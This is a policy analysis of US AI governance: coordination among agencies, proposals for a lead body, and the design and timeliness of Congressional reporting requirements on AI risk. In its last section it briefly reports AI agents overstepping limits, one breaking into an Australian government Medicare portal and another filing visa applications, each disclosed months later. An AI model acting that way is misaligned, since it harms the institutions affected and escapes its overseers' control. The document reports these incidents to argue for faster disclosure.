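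The institute's complaint about duplication is mainly about agencies separately working out how to buy and use AI. But some duplication in testing is worth the money. If two laboratories disagree about whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, the government learns that the answer is uncertain, which it might not have learned from one laboratory.

Wiles is a counterexample to the claim that coordinators without authority fail. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, coordinating the departments and agencies that worked on AI policy. A chief of staff has no statutory power to command departments, but secretaries knew that she could speak for Trump. Her record was mixed, since those months included the canceled signing in May and the export controls that cut parts of the NSA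 off from a model it was supposed to judge. Still, she seems to have had more influence over the agencies than the director whose post Congress had created for the cyber part of the job.

After the chief of staff left, the headline described a "void". More accurately, coordination without legal authority can work while a trusted person does it, but may not last after that person leaves. This is a weaker premise than the original, but it may be a better reason to legislate, because the next chief of staff might have no interest in AI.

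The premise that a statutory lead would do better is the least certain of the four. The National Cyber Director's role is established by statute, but Cairncross still lost his influence and his job. A clear assignment also isn't enough without enough staff to carry it out. In 2022 the Pentagon chose an office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 the office had filled three of its 10 authorized positions, according to a GAO finding reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

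A statutory lead would do better than a coordinator only if the law gave it at least money for staff, a right to other agencies' test results, and the power to make decisions those agencies must accept. A law that created only a title would mostly make the position harder to abolish.

### What could go wrong

Opponents of a single body worry about losing expertise. The NSA's hackers and the weapons laboratories' specialists rely on the colleagues, data and facilities around them. If Congress moved these experts to a new agency, their knowledge would start to go out of date. A lead body that borrowed them would avoid this, but their home agencies would decide whom to lend, and agencies rarely volunteer their best people.

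Reorganization also takes time. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 by combining all or part of 22 agencies. GAO put the merger on its list of high-risk government programs the next year, and some of the department's management problems were still on the list two decades later. An AI agency would be tiny by comparison. The America First Policy Institute counts 20 to 30 full-time employees at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. But even a small reorganization would leave developers unsure for some months whom to call, and they could release a new generation of models in that time.

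A single body might also be easier for companies to capture, so that it came to serve the industry it oversees. It would need to hire from the companies it judged, and many of its staff would expect to return to them. The institute puts median pay for software engineers in the industry at over $500,000 a year, about twice the federal maximum. The concern is fair, but dividing the work hasn't prevented industry influence. Several agencies worked on the draft executive order in May 2026, and David Sacks still got it stopped by going to the president. A lead with a legal duty to decide would at least have had to explain a change of mind to Congress.

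In designing a law, I would give most weight to the objection that a single lead can be a single point of failure. CAISI lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its research. If it had been the only tester, the government might have had no good assessment of new models, but the NSA kept working with Mythos throughout. Congress could keep this backup by leaving other agencies' powers alone, though those agencies could then still act without the lead, as Commerce did in June with its export controls.

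### Four precedents

In 2018 John Bolton, then the new National Security Advisor, eliminated the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator, which no statute protected. In December 2020 the government learned that Russian hackers had spent months inside several departments' networks after tampering with updates to SolarWinds software. Nobody has shown that a coordinator would have caught an intrusion that the agencies responsible for detection missed, although eliminating the post looked like a mistake in hindsight.

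Biodefense is a closer match for AI because health, agriculture, defense and intelligence agencies all work on it. In 2018 Trump made the health secretary chair of a steering committee for the national biodefense strategy. In February 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading, GAO reported that the agencies had not clearly settled how to make joint decisions, such as how to share resources, or who would enforce those decisions. The health secretary led the White House's coronavirus task force for about four weeks before Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge.

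The audit is good evidence that making one department the lead doesn't let it move another department's money or people. It is weaker evidence about a lead with statutory power over the other departments, which the health secretary did not have. The pandemic as a whole is inconclusive too, since it overwhelmed governments organized in very different ways.

Congress then created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness by statute in December 2022, and the office opened the following summer. In 2025 the second Trump administration left it almost without staff, without having to repeal the statute.

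President Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order in August 2004, in response to the failure to share intelligence before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress wrote it into law that December. The center brings together analysts from different agencies and gives them access to intelligence that those agencies used to keep separate. It also plans counterterrorism work across the government and can assign roles to other agencies, but the law forbids it to direct the operations that follow.

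That model is attractive for judging AI systems, because an NSA hacker and a weapons-laboratory biologist could look at the same test results without either agency giving up its powers. But people who share a building can still fail to connect what they know. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told the US embassy that he was worried about his son's extremism, and on Christmas Day the son tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found 14 points of failure across the government, several of them at the center. It's hard to say whether the center has been worth having. The United States has not had another attack on the scale of 2001, but it also changed its airport security, its surveillance and its wars, and no one can separate the center's effect from theirs.

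Frazier argues for a stronger National Cyber Director, using the US Trade Representative as an example. The State Department led trade negotiations through the 1950s, and Congress worried that foreign policy was steering trade decisions. In 1962 Congress created a special trade representative, a post now in the Executive Office of the President. It later gave the post more money and legal authority, and by the end of the 1970s the representative had "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating how the government carried it out. So a White House office can take the lead from a powerful department, though this one took well over a decade to do so.

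Trade had advantages that AI lacks. Foreign governments want to deal with one negotiator, and a negotiation ends in a text that everyone can read. The Constitution also gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and Congress often has to pass a law before an agreement can take effect, so the president needs a representative whom legislators trust. Nothing comparable forces the NSA, Commerce and Energy to agree on one view of an AI model. Even in trade, the statute doesn't require the president to use the official it names. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US tariff talks with China that opened in Geneva in May 2025, and the Trade Representative also took part.

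The precedents suggest that legislation does more to keep an office in existence than to give it power, though the pandemic office is a warning that legislation may not be enough to keep an office in existence.

### The proposals

Congress has considered this choice before. In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for extreme AI risks, meaning AI help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Developers would have needed a license to release the most powerful models. The senators left open who should grant it and offered four options: a committee modeled on the one for foreign investment, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. A bill that December would have given the job to a new review office in Commerce. The bill lapsed when the congressional session ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

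The main proposals from 2026 mostly ask for less.

| Proposal | What it would create | Powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | CAISI as a statutory center in Commerce | Evaluate American and foreign systems, analyze audits of developers, write voluntary standards | Discussion draft dated June 2, 2026, without a bill number |
| Foresight hubs (America First Policy Institute) | Statutory footing for CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats | Gather information from companies, help set intelligence priorities, warn senior officials | Think-tank recommendation |
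| Stronger ONCD (Frazier) | A National Cyber Director with a wider legal mandate | Lead the response to emerging cyber risks, check agencies' rules for conflicts, have more say over cyber spending | Published proposal, June 2026 |
| AI Assurance Compact (Cilluffo and Sellers) | A framework joining developers, government and infrastructure operators | Independent evaluators inside laboratories; limits or suspensions when safeguards fall short | Published proposal, September 2026 |

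The Great American AI Act would come closest to creating a single civilian body for testing AI. The bill, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give Commerce 60 days to establish a center and another three months to appoint its director. Commerce would have to consult OSTP, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security when setting it up. The center would measure national security risks from AI and look for ways to keep people from using it to develop chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Given CAISI's experience over the past year, establishing the center in law would be very useful.

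But the center would mainly evaluate and advise. Its guidelines would be voluntary, and it would work with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies "as appropriate". If the center thought a model was too dangerous and the NSA disagreed, the center's duties wouldn't give it the final say. The draft also has sections on jobs, schools, free speech and the federalization of state laws on AI model development. Any of these could keep the bill from passing, even if nobody objected to the center.

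The America First Policy Institute focuses more on spotting problems early than on deciding how to respond. It argues that a small team following trends in computing could have predicted AI's energy shortage years ahead. Under its proposal, CAISI would be a "front door" for companies and follow foreign competition, while the Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio created in 2025, would contribute knowledge of adversaries and military technology. The institute wants $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI, which by the institute's count has received $30 million in total since 2024 and has no regular annual appropriation.

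The funding is probably the most useful part of this plan, because a center with 30 people can't test every important model, whatever the center's legal status. The institute opposes diversity programs and also wants a statute to stop a future administration from giving them to either office. Supporters of other causes could make the same argument for a statute. Both hubs would warn senior officials about foreign AI, and the plan's weak point is that it doesn't say who would reconcile their warnings if they differed.

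Frazier's wording would only partly settle who is in charge. It would give the director "primary responsibility" for national cyber strategy "within the Executive Office of the President", which would help in a dispute with OSTP or the NSC staff. That authority would not extend to Treasury, which is outside that office and whose secretary took over the response to Mythos. Frazier's other phrase, "lead responsibility" for devising and executing the response to emerging cyber risks, would be broader, but ONCD is so small that other agencies would have to carry out most of the response. A cyber office would also be an odd choice to manage AI risks involving biological viruses.

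Cilluffo and Sellers, who work on infrastructure security at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, think the choice of body matters less than its mission. An AI czar, a new force, existing agencies or a mixture could take charge, provided that there are "clear objectives, authorities and accountability". Under their plan, independent evaluators would follow a model through training, internal use and release, with nearly the same access as the developer's employees. Developers would have to make a credible case for safety before going ahead with high-consequence work. If the safeguards were no longer adequate for the risks, "designated authorities" could require limits or a temporary suspension.

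They are right that a new title accomplishes little. But under their plan the choice of body matters more than they acknowledge, because whoever could suspend a frontier model would hold more power over the industry than any official does now. Developers, the Pentagon and Congress would care very much whether that person worked at Commerce or the NSA.

President Trump has chosen to act quickly rather than seek a statute. In September he compared a proposed "AI Force" to the Space Force but gave few details of its mission or authority (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*). Congress had to pass a law to make the Space Force a military service, but the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced about two weeks after making that comparison, needed only his instruction. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, calls the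 group's chair, Jay Clayton, a czar, but he is hardly in sole charge. Carter reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members. Their presence should make departments take the group seriously, but it also means that Clayton must persuade a vice president who outranks him and a Treasury secretary with his own AI policy.

A statutory committee like the one that reviews foreign investment looks like the best fit for the narrow job of judging a dangerous AI model. It would leave the experts where they are, put one agency in charge of each case and require a decision by a deadline. It would also survive a change of chief of staff. The investment committee has drawbacks, including secrecy and a heavy burden on companies, and a 90-day process would be too slow for many AI releases. The larger obstacle is that the government has no general power to stop an American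 company from releasing a model at home. The investment committee's deadlines work because the president has a statutory power to block the deal. Unless Congress created a similar power over AI releases, the new committee's decisions would only be advice.

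## What a report to Congress is, and which ones are owed on AI

Before Congress lets any official stop the release of an AI model, its members will want to know how dangerous the models are. Most of the people who can tell them work for the president. Members can ask these officials, but they may answer late or not at all. Congress can also pass a law that requires them to answer. This is called a reporting requirement, and it specifies which official must report, which committees get the information, what it must cover and when it is due.

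### Five kinds of requirement

Congress puts many reporting requirements into the annual defense act. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, and contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, by the count in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The reporting requirements in these acts come in five kinds.

- A one-off report is due once. The fiscal 2026 act requires one on advanced AI by January 31, 2027.
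- A recurring report is due at regular intervals, usually every year. Under the fiscal 2025 act, the Pentagon must report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.
- A briefing is a meeting at which officials explain something and take questions. It need not leave any document behind. The Pentagon had until August 1, 2026 to brief Congress on its AI "sandboxes", which are isolated computing environments where staff can experiment.
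- A certification is a formal statement that a condition holds, and an official often has to make it before taking a step that worries Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) gives an example: the Defense Secretary may not eliminate certain teams that test the Pentagon's cyber defenses without first sending Congress a certification.
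- An event-triggered notification is due within a fixed time after something happens. If the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons, it must tell Congress in writing within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected length of the waiver.

A yearly report can show how a risk has changed, but it is a poor way to warn anyone. A report due every January would have covered Claude Mythos Preview about nine months after Anthropic announced the model. A 30-day notice is much faster, but it only works for events that legislators thought of when they wrote the law. For example, under the notice requirement for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon has to say how long a waiver should last, but it doesn't have to notify Congress again if it extends the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update.

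A presidential order can also trigger one of these duties. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days. That update would require officials to brief Congress on the new version.

Committees request some reports in the documents that accompany a bill, rather than in the law itself. Agencies usually comply, because the same members will write next year's bill. For fiscal 2027, the House Armed Services Committee considered one such request, which directs the Pentagon to assess how it will deploy code securely and modernize vulnerable old software as AI-assisted attacks increase.

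### Hearings and letters

Unlike a report, a hearing lets a member challenge an evasive answer on the spot. But each member typically gets five minutes, and a witness can promise to answer later in writing. Hearings also depend on a chair who wants to hold them.

Letters are even faster. On May 13, 2026, five weeks after the Mythos announcement, 35 members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Both parties were well represented. The signers included Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who published an AI bill together the next month, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican who soon afterward proposed a yearly report on advanced AI.

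The members pointed out that more than 99 percent of the software flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it announced the model. They asked Cairncross to bring agencies and companies together, with CISA as the lead agency for coordinating repairs, and gave him seven tasks. These included planning for a surge in reports of software flaws and preparing for emergencies such as the theft of a frontier model. He was also asked to set up a process for detecting sudden jumps in what models can do, in biology and AI research as well as hacking, with "a mechanism for timely congressional briefings" when a jump affects national security.

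The members wanted a briefing for their staff within 30 days and a written reply within 45 days. They wanted the reply to name the responsible agencies, give a timeline and list any laws that Congress should change.

These questions are better than those in most reporting requirements, but Cairncross had no legal duty to answer them. Less than three weeks later, Trump's Executive Order 14409 made Treasury the lead for the clearinghouse on software flaws, although the members had wanted CISA to coordinate repairs. Cairncross left in November. If a statute had required answers to the questions, that duty would have passed to his successor.

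A letter also represents only the people who sign it. Members of the minority party rely heavily on letters because they can't pass a law or issue a subpoena on their own. In a letter that Senate Democrats published, a senator asked the Department of Homeland Security for a national plan on AI-assisted hacking by July 1, 2026. Letters can still get results when the signers control something the agency needs, such as its budget or a nominee's confirmation.

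### Section 1535, phrase by phrase

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the fiscal 2026 defense act, requires the one-off report due in January 2027. It told the Defense Secretary to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and names 13 officials as members, including the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. All are from the military or the Defense Department, so the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, the Commerce Department's testing center and CISA have no guaranteed seat.

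The Deputy Secretary of Defense "shall submit" the report. The deputy also co-chairs the committee with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so he will be describing his own group's work. Because one person is responsible, Congress knows whom to call if the report is late. The other members therefore don't have to sign it, and a general who disagrees has no right under this section to add a dissent.

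The report goes to the "congressional defense committees", which federal law defines as the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. The definition doesn't include the intelligence, commerce or homeland security committees.

Its subject is "the findings of the Steering Committee" on six matters:

1. a policy for handling AI more advanced than anything that exists today
2. a forecast of where the technology is going
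3. the paths that adversaries might take
4. the effects of advanced AI on military networks and on the officers who will command with it
5. a strategy for adopting AI safely, including ways for people to override it, with an estimate of the money and staff needed
6. the threats from adversaries' AI, with options for countering them

The word "findings" is broad enough that the deputy could arguably comply by only summarizing the policy and strategy that the committee has to write. Congress also didn't define "artificial general intelligence", which the section mentions several times. Lawfare explains that people commonly take the term to mean AI that could do most jobs requiring human thought. An author using a strict definition could report that no such system is in sight, while another using a looser one could call the matter urgent.

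The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027, which gave it ten months if it started on time. It has to meet at least once every three months, so it might meet only three or four times before then, according to Basumallik and colleagues. It has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who would write something that satisfies the law and put off the harder disagreements.

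Congress also didn't require anyone to tell it whether the committee had been set up. As of June 30, 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had created it. In March, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sent a letter asking for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for the committee, which shows how members can use letters to request information that a statute doesn't require.

The report must be "in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex". The deputy must also publish the unclassified part, but the section sets no deadline for publication.

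The section's "requirements and authorities" end on December 31, 2027. This gives the committee 11 months after the report to put its ideas into practice, with no further product due. The wording also seems to mean that if the deputy hasn't sent the report by then, he no longer has to.

The Super Intelligence Force's own report is due about two weeks after this one. Emil Michael is likely to contribute to both, since he is a vice chair of the Force and his Pentagon post, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, gives him a seat on the steering committee. This overlap could save work and keep the two reports consistent, but legislators who hope for a second opinion may not get an independent one.

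### The main requirements and proposals

Another section of the same act, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), creates a Pentagon team to set standards for the AI models the department uses. Congress wrote the intelligence community's annual threat assessment into law in December 2020. The assessment covers every serious threat to the country, including AI.

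The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text of the next defense act on December 8, 2026. This ended the deadlock over the bill's contents, but the House and Senate still disagreed over how to pass it. Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee planned to take up the 4,110-page bill the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including money to keep the government open. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

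The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also contains the yearly authorization for the intelligence agencies, another common place for reporting requirements.

Three other proposals from 2026 are mainly or partly about reports. Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act*. Warner also introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). Harrigan drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) as a change to the House's defense bill.

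| Requirement or proposal | Who reports | To whom | How often | When it ends | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Armed services and appropriations committees | Once, by January 31, 2027 | December 31, 2027 | Law |
| Section 1533 | Secretary of Defense | Armed services and appropriations committees | A briefing after each of four milestones; later a yearly report | Team ends December 31, 2030; reports on its successor run through 2033 | Law |
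| Report on lethal autonomous weapons | Defense Department | Armed services and appropriations committees | Yearly | December 31, 2029 | Law |
| Annual threat assessment | Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence and armed services committees | Yearly | No end date | Law |
| Fiscal 2027 defense bill | Mostly the Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Depends on the section | Depends on the section | Depends on the section | Final text released December 8; not yet law |
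| China AI Power Report Act | Secretaries of Commerce and State | Seven committees, including intelligence and commerce | Within 180 days, then yearly for three years | After the fourth report | Introduced in the Senate |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | NIST, CISA, the NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and others | Intelligence committees and several others | Four one-off reports and a strategic plan | Each duty ends on delivery | Introduced in the Senate |
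| Harrigan amendment | Secretary of Defense | Armed services committees | Within 180 days, again 180 days later, then yearly | No end date | Drafted in June for the House defense bill |

Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of *completing* each milestone, such as creating the team (due by June 1, 2026) or finishing the standards (due a year later). If the Pentagon misses a deadline, it owes no briefing until it completes the work, so committees would hear least when the work was going badly. Requiring briefings on fixed dates would avoid this.

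The Defense Secretary must use the team's standards to assess all of the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and purely experimental systems don't count. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems might have few users. A model that helps a dozen officers plan cyberattacks could easily matter more than a writing assistant with 50,000 users.

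### Facts and options

Committees need both facts about a risk and options for responding to it. The annual threat assessment offers only facts and forecasts, since American intelligence agencies traditionally leave policy recommendations to others. The section 1533 briefings cover progress. Section 1535 requires options, but they are for the Pentagon's use and need not include changes to the law.

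Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act is the most useful of the proposals in this respect. It would require NIST and CISA to send Congress a plan identifying what agencies can do under existing law or the "specific legislative amendments" they need. Another report would cover the process agencies use to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. AI now finds so many flaws that the old balance between disclosing and keeping them may be wrong, and the bill would require the intelligence director to say whether it is.

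The reports are only a small part of this bill, which would also require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release and would fine violators at least $100,000 a day. Companies that would tolerate the reports may well oppose the rest, so the reports might be more likely to pass in a separate bill.

The China AI Power Report Act would require a report on 16 subjects, from the number of transistors on Chinese chips to the price of humanoid robots. It would also have officials compare leading Chinese models with American ones on hacking, biology and the ability to speed up AI research. Such a report would be valuable to specialists but a lot of work to write. The bill's request for recommendations is narrower. Officials would assess how well US export controls work and recommend ways to strengthen them, which leaves little room to argue that some controls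 do more harm than good.

Harrigan's amendment would go furthest. The Pentagon would run war games on advanced AI, prepare plans for a crisis and consider whether to build such a system itself in a secure facility. The yearly report would measure progress against benchmarks and explain each one missed, and the department's chief AI officer would recommend legislation. That officer would also write the benchmarks, and so could be tempted to set easy ones. Still, requiring an explanation for each failure is a good idea, and section 1535 has no such requirement. The amendment also defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains.

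### The risks that fall between the reports

If an American company's model turned out to be good at helping people make a dangerous virus, none of the AI requirements in the table that are already in force would specifically oblige an official to tell Congress. The steering committee's report covers military adoption of AI and foreign adversaries. The threat assessment could mention the problem but doesn't have to. Executive Order 14409, which covers advanced hacking models, requires no report to Congress, and the yearly report under the 2020 AI law deals mainly with research.

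The same is true when a developer loses control of a model, or a thief copies one from an American company. The intelligence agencies have a general duty to keep their two oversight committees informed of their activities, so those committees may learn of a foreign theft in secret. They might not hear about an accident inside an American laboratory that involved no foreign government.

The proposals would only partly fill these gaps. Under the China AI Power Report Act, Congress would learn about China's efforts to prevent a loss of control over AI systems, but not about American efforts. Warner's other bill would create a public database of AI incidents that relies on voluntary reports. Harrigan's bill would cover weapons and autonomous models, but from the Pentagon's point of view.

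Congress gets far more AI reports from the Pentagon than from the civilian agencies that deal with companies, hospitals and banks. This is because committees write reporting requirements for the agencies they oversee, and the armed services committees can put theirs in a defense bill that passes every year.

Some gaps in reporting to Congress arise because agencies don't receive the information they would need to report. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the Defense Secretary create reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors. The House Armed Services Committee had earlier published a subcommittee draft with a program for reporting and fixing AI incidents within the department. Both measures would give the Pentagon better information to pass on, but they wouldn't cover developers that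 do no military work.

### A model provision

A single yearly report could cover most of this ground. The draft below has eight clauses, each followed by the reason for it.

1. *By March 1 of each year, the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy shall report on emerging AI security risks to the armed services, intelligence, commerce and homeland security committees of both chambers.* One official has to be answerable. The head of OSTP needs Senate confirmation and can cover biology as well as hacking, which would be awkward for the National Cyber Director. OSTP is small, so if Congress ever creates a lead body for AI, that body should take over the job.

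2. *The report shall address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, theft of models, rivals' military AI and loss of control, and shall state what has changed for each since the last report.* A fixed list keeps an author from skipping an embarrassing subject. The comparison with last year spares readers the background they already know. The clause should apply to American and foreign models alike.

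3. *The Director of National Intelligence, the NSA Director and the Secretaries of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Health shall each contribute a signed assessment, and the report shall describe any disagreement.* Without this clause, agencies would probably negotiate until they had a sentence that nobody objected to. If the NSA thinks a model is dangerous and Commerce doesn't, legislators should know that.

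4. *For each risk that has grown, the report shall present at least two options, one under existing law and one that requires legislation, with the likely cost of each and the main argument against it.* Two options are harder to use as a sales pitch than one recommendation. Limiting the clause to risks that have grown should keep the report short enough to read.

5. *Each report shall name the developments that would require urgent notice, and the Director shall notify the committees within 15 days of learning of one.* This adds an event-triggered notification to the yearly report. The list might include the theft of a frontier model, or a test in which a model gives a novice serious help with a virus. Because officials would revise it every year, Congress wouldn't have to predict in 2027 what will matter in 2031.

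6. *The Director shall brief the committees by April 1, whether or not the report is finished.* The fixed date avoids the problem with section 1533, where a delay in the work also delays the briefing. An official who has to appear anyway has a reason to finish on time.

7. *The report shall be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the Director shall publish the unclassified part within 30 days.* Section 1535 has nearly the same rule but no date for publication.

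8. *This section shall end when the Director has delivered five reports.* Congress would then have to decide whether the reports were worth renewing. Counting reports instead of years means that an official can't escape the duty by being late.

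## Whether regular reports keep legislators informed

Even a well-drafted reporting requirement only obliges an official to send Congress a report. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives novices serious help with growing a dangerous virus. Before this finding can change a law, an agency has to learn of it and report it while it still matters. Then someone in Congress with the power to respond has to read the report and find something in it worth acting on.

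Regular reports therefore work only if the executive knows of the risk, they arrive in time, someone in Congress reads them and can act, and they offer real options. Reports on AI are too new to have much of a track record, but reports on other subjects have a long one.

### What the executive knows

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI program that carries out computer tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Nobody told the government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". American agencies also depend on developers to tell them about such incidents. Anthropic did not disclose until October that its model had filed visa applications in May and August.

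Suppose the portal had belonged to the US government, the breach had happened on June 15, and the developer had told the responsible agency on September 15. Congress would have learned of the breach at very different times depending on which rules applied.

| Rule | When Congress hears | Time since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report, due March 1 | March 1, 2027 | 8½ months |
| Quarterly briefing, on the first day of each quarter | October 1, 2026 | 3½ months |
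| Notice within 15 days after the agency learns | By September 30, 2026 | 3½ months |
| The same notice, plus a duty on developers to tell the agency within 72 hours of finding a breach | By July 3, 2026, if the developer notices at once | 18 days |

The annual report does poorly. The quarterly briefing does almost as well as the event-triggered notification, but only because of when the developer happened to call. If the developer had called on October 2, legislators would have waited until January for the next briefing.

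Three of the 3½ months passed before any official knew of the breach. Only a reporting duty on the developer, not the agency, could have shortened that delay, and Congress would find such a duty much harder to pass than another reporting requirement for an agency. Even then, the reporting period would begin when the developer noticed the breach, which might be weeks after it happened.

A breach with such minor effects could also fall below the threshold for an event-triggered notification. It would be far below the catastrophic-risk threshold in Obernolte and Trahan's bill. A quarterly briefing on all known incidents would include it, so there is a case for having both regular briefings and event-triggered notifications.

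A reporting requirement can also make an agency find things out. Lawfare points out that some requirements force the executive branch to take a position, which leads agencies to give the issue higher priority and discuss it with each other. Basumallik and colleagues hope that the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI will work this way, because programs inside the department compete fiercely for its leaders' attention. Agencies can benefit in this way even if nobody in Congress reads the report. But a requirement can't produce information that an agency has no way to get. Intelligence agencies can study a Chinese model without its developer's permission, while CAISI sees unreleased American models only if the companies agree.

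### How quickly the facts age

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

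At that rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and grows about tenfold in a year. Suppose the test results in an annual report are six months old when Congress gets it, which is quite possible if several agencies have to approve the text. The horizon would already be about three times as long as the reported figure. A member who consults the report just before the next one arrives would be using results that are 18 months old. By then the horizon would have doubled five times, to 32 times the reported figure.

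A quarterly briefing with month-old results would be off by a factor of about 1.2 on the day it was given and a little over 2 just before the next one. That error is still large, but a legislator could allow for it.

The actual figures are similar. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours, though on a newer and harder set of tasks. A committee still relying on the March 2025 figure would have thought that models could do about an hour's work, when some could do several days' work.

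The Pentagon's schedule has the same problem. Its standards for assessing AI models aren't due until June 2027, almost 18 months after Congress asked for them. Basumallik and colleagues note that developers release new frontier models many times a year, but they concede that Congress sometimes sets deadlines too short for an agency to do the job properly.

A model's time horizon does not measure how dangerous it is, so tripling the horizon does not triple the danger. Performance on METR's tasks is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus. The danger from hacking also depends on who can use the model and how many flaws defenders have already fixed. Risk can stay flat while the horizon doubles several times, then jump when a model can do the one step that used to stop attackers. It can also fall as models improve, if defenders make better use of them than attackers do.

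The calculation gives a rough estimate of how long statements such as "current models cannot do this" stay accurate. Many other facts in a report stay accurate much longer. The number of people at CAISI, the agency responsible for a task and the money spent on it may change little in a year, so an annual report is a good place for them.

### Late, missing and uncounted reports

Information also ages while a report waits to be written, and the executive branch has many reports to write. Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) counts 3,359 new reporting requirements in the laws that the 115th Congress passed in 2017 and 2018, more than half of them in two spending acts and two defense acts. Researchers searched all the laws for provisions that mentioned both a report and Congress, then examined each one. The true number is higher, because the search missed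 unusual wording and left out the requests that committees make in the documents accompanying bills.

GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) counts 513 new reporting requirements for the Pentagon in fiscal 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal 2020. The auditors interviewed officials from 11 parts of the department that together handled more than 80 percent of the reporting work. The office in charge took three to six months to find the requirements in new laws and decide who should respond to each. It often chose wrongly, and one part of the department said it contested between a quarter and half of its assignments.

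Representative Harrigan's proposal would give the Pentagon 180 days to deliver its first report on advanced AI. A six-month wait before work starts would use up that time, but officials in much of the department read the laws themselves and start early. The armed services committees had also begun sending spreadsheets of their requirements, so the wait may be shorter now.

Nobody can say how often reports arrive late. GAO found that the Pentagon didn't track this consistently. About two-thirds of its active reporting requirements depended on another event and had no fixed due date. Its tracking system could also list a report as overdue after Congress had received it, because nobody had closed the entry. Katherine Yon Ebright of the Brennan Center told Federal News Network that the department must now submit more than 1,000 reports a year. She said outside groups and members of Congress have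 found substantial shortfalls, but the full extent is not public.

Nearly a third of the 311 unclassified international agreements and nonbinding deals that the executive reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025 were reported late, according to a GAO review cited in Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*. Congress heard about one of them almost five months after officials had concluded it. Notifications triggered by an event should be the fastest kind, and here the event is the executive's own signature, so officials can't claim they didn't know about it. Just Security's *Analyzing Previously Undisclosed Use of Force Reports* also calls the executive's reporting on troops under the War Powers Resolution "spotty", particularly for Africa.

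Congress has tried to make missing reports easier to spot. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act of 2022 requires agencies to give the Government Publishing Office (GPO) an electronic copy of most reports. The copy is due 30 to 60 days after the agency sends the original to Congress, according to GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports*. By 2026 GPO had posted more than 1,000 reports from 90 agencies online, twice as many as in October 2024.

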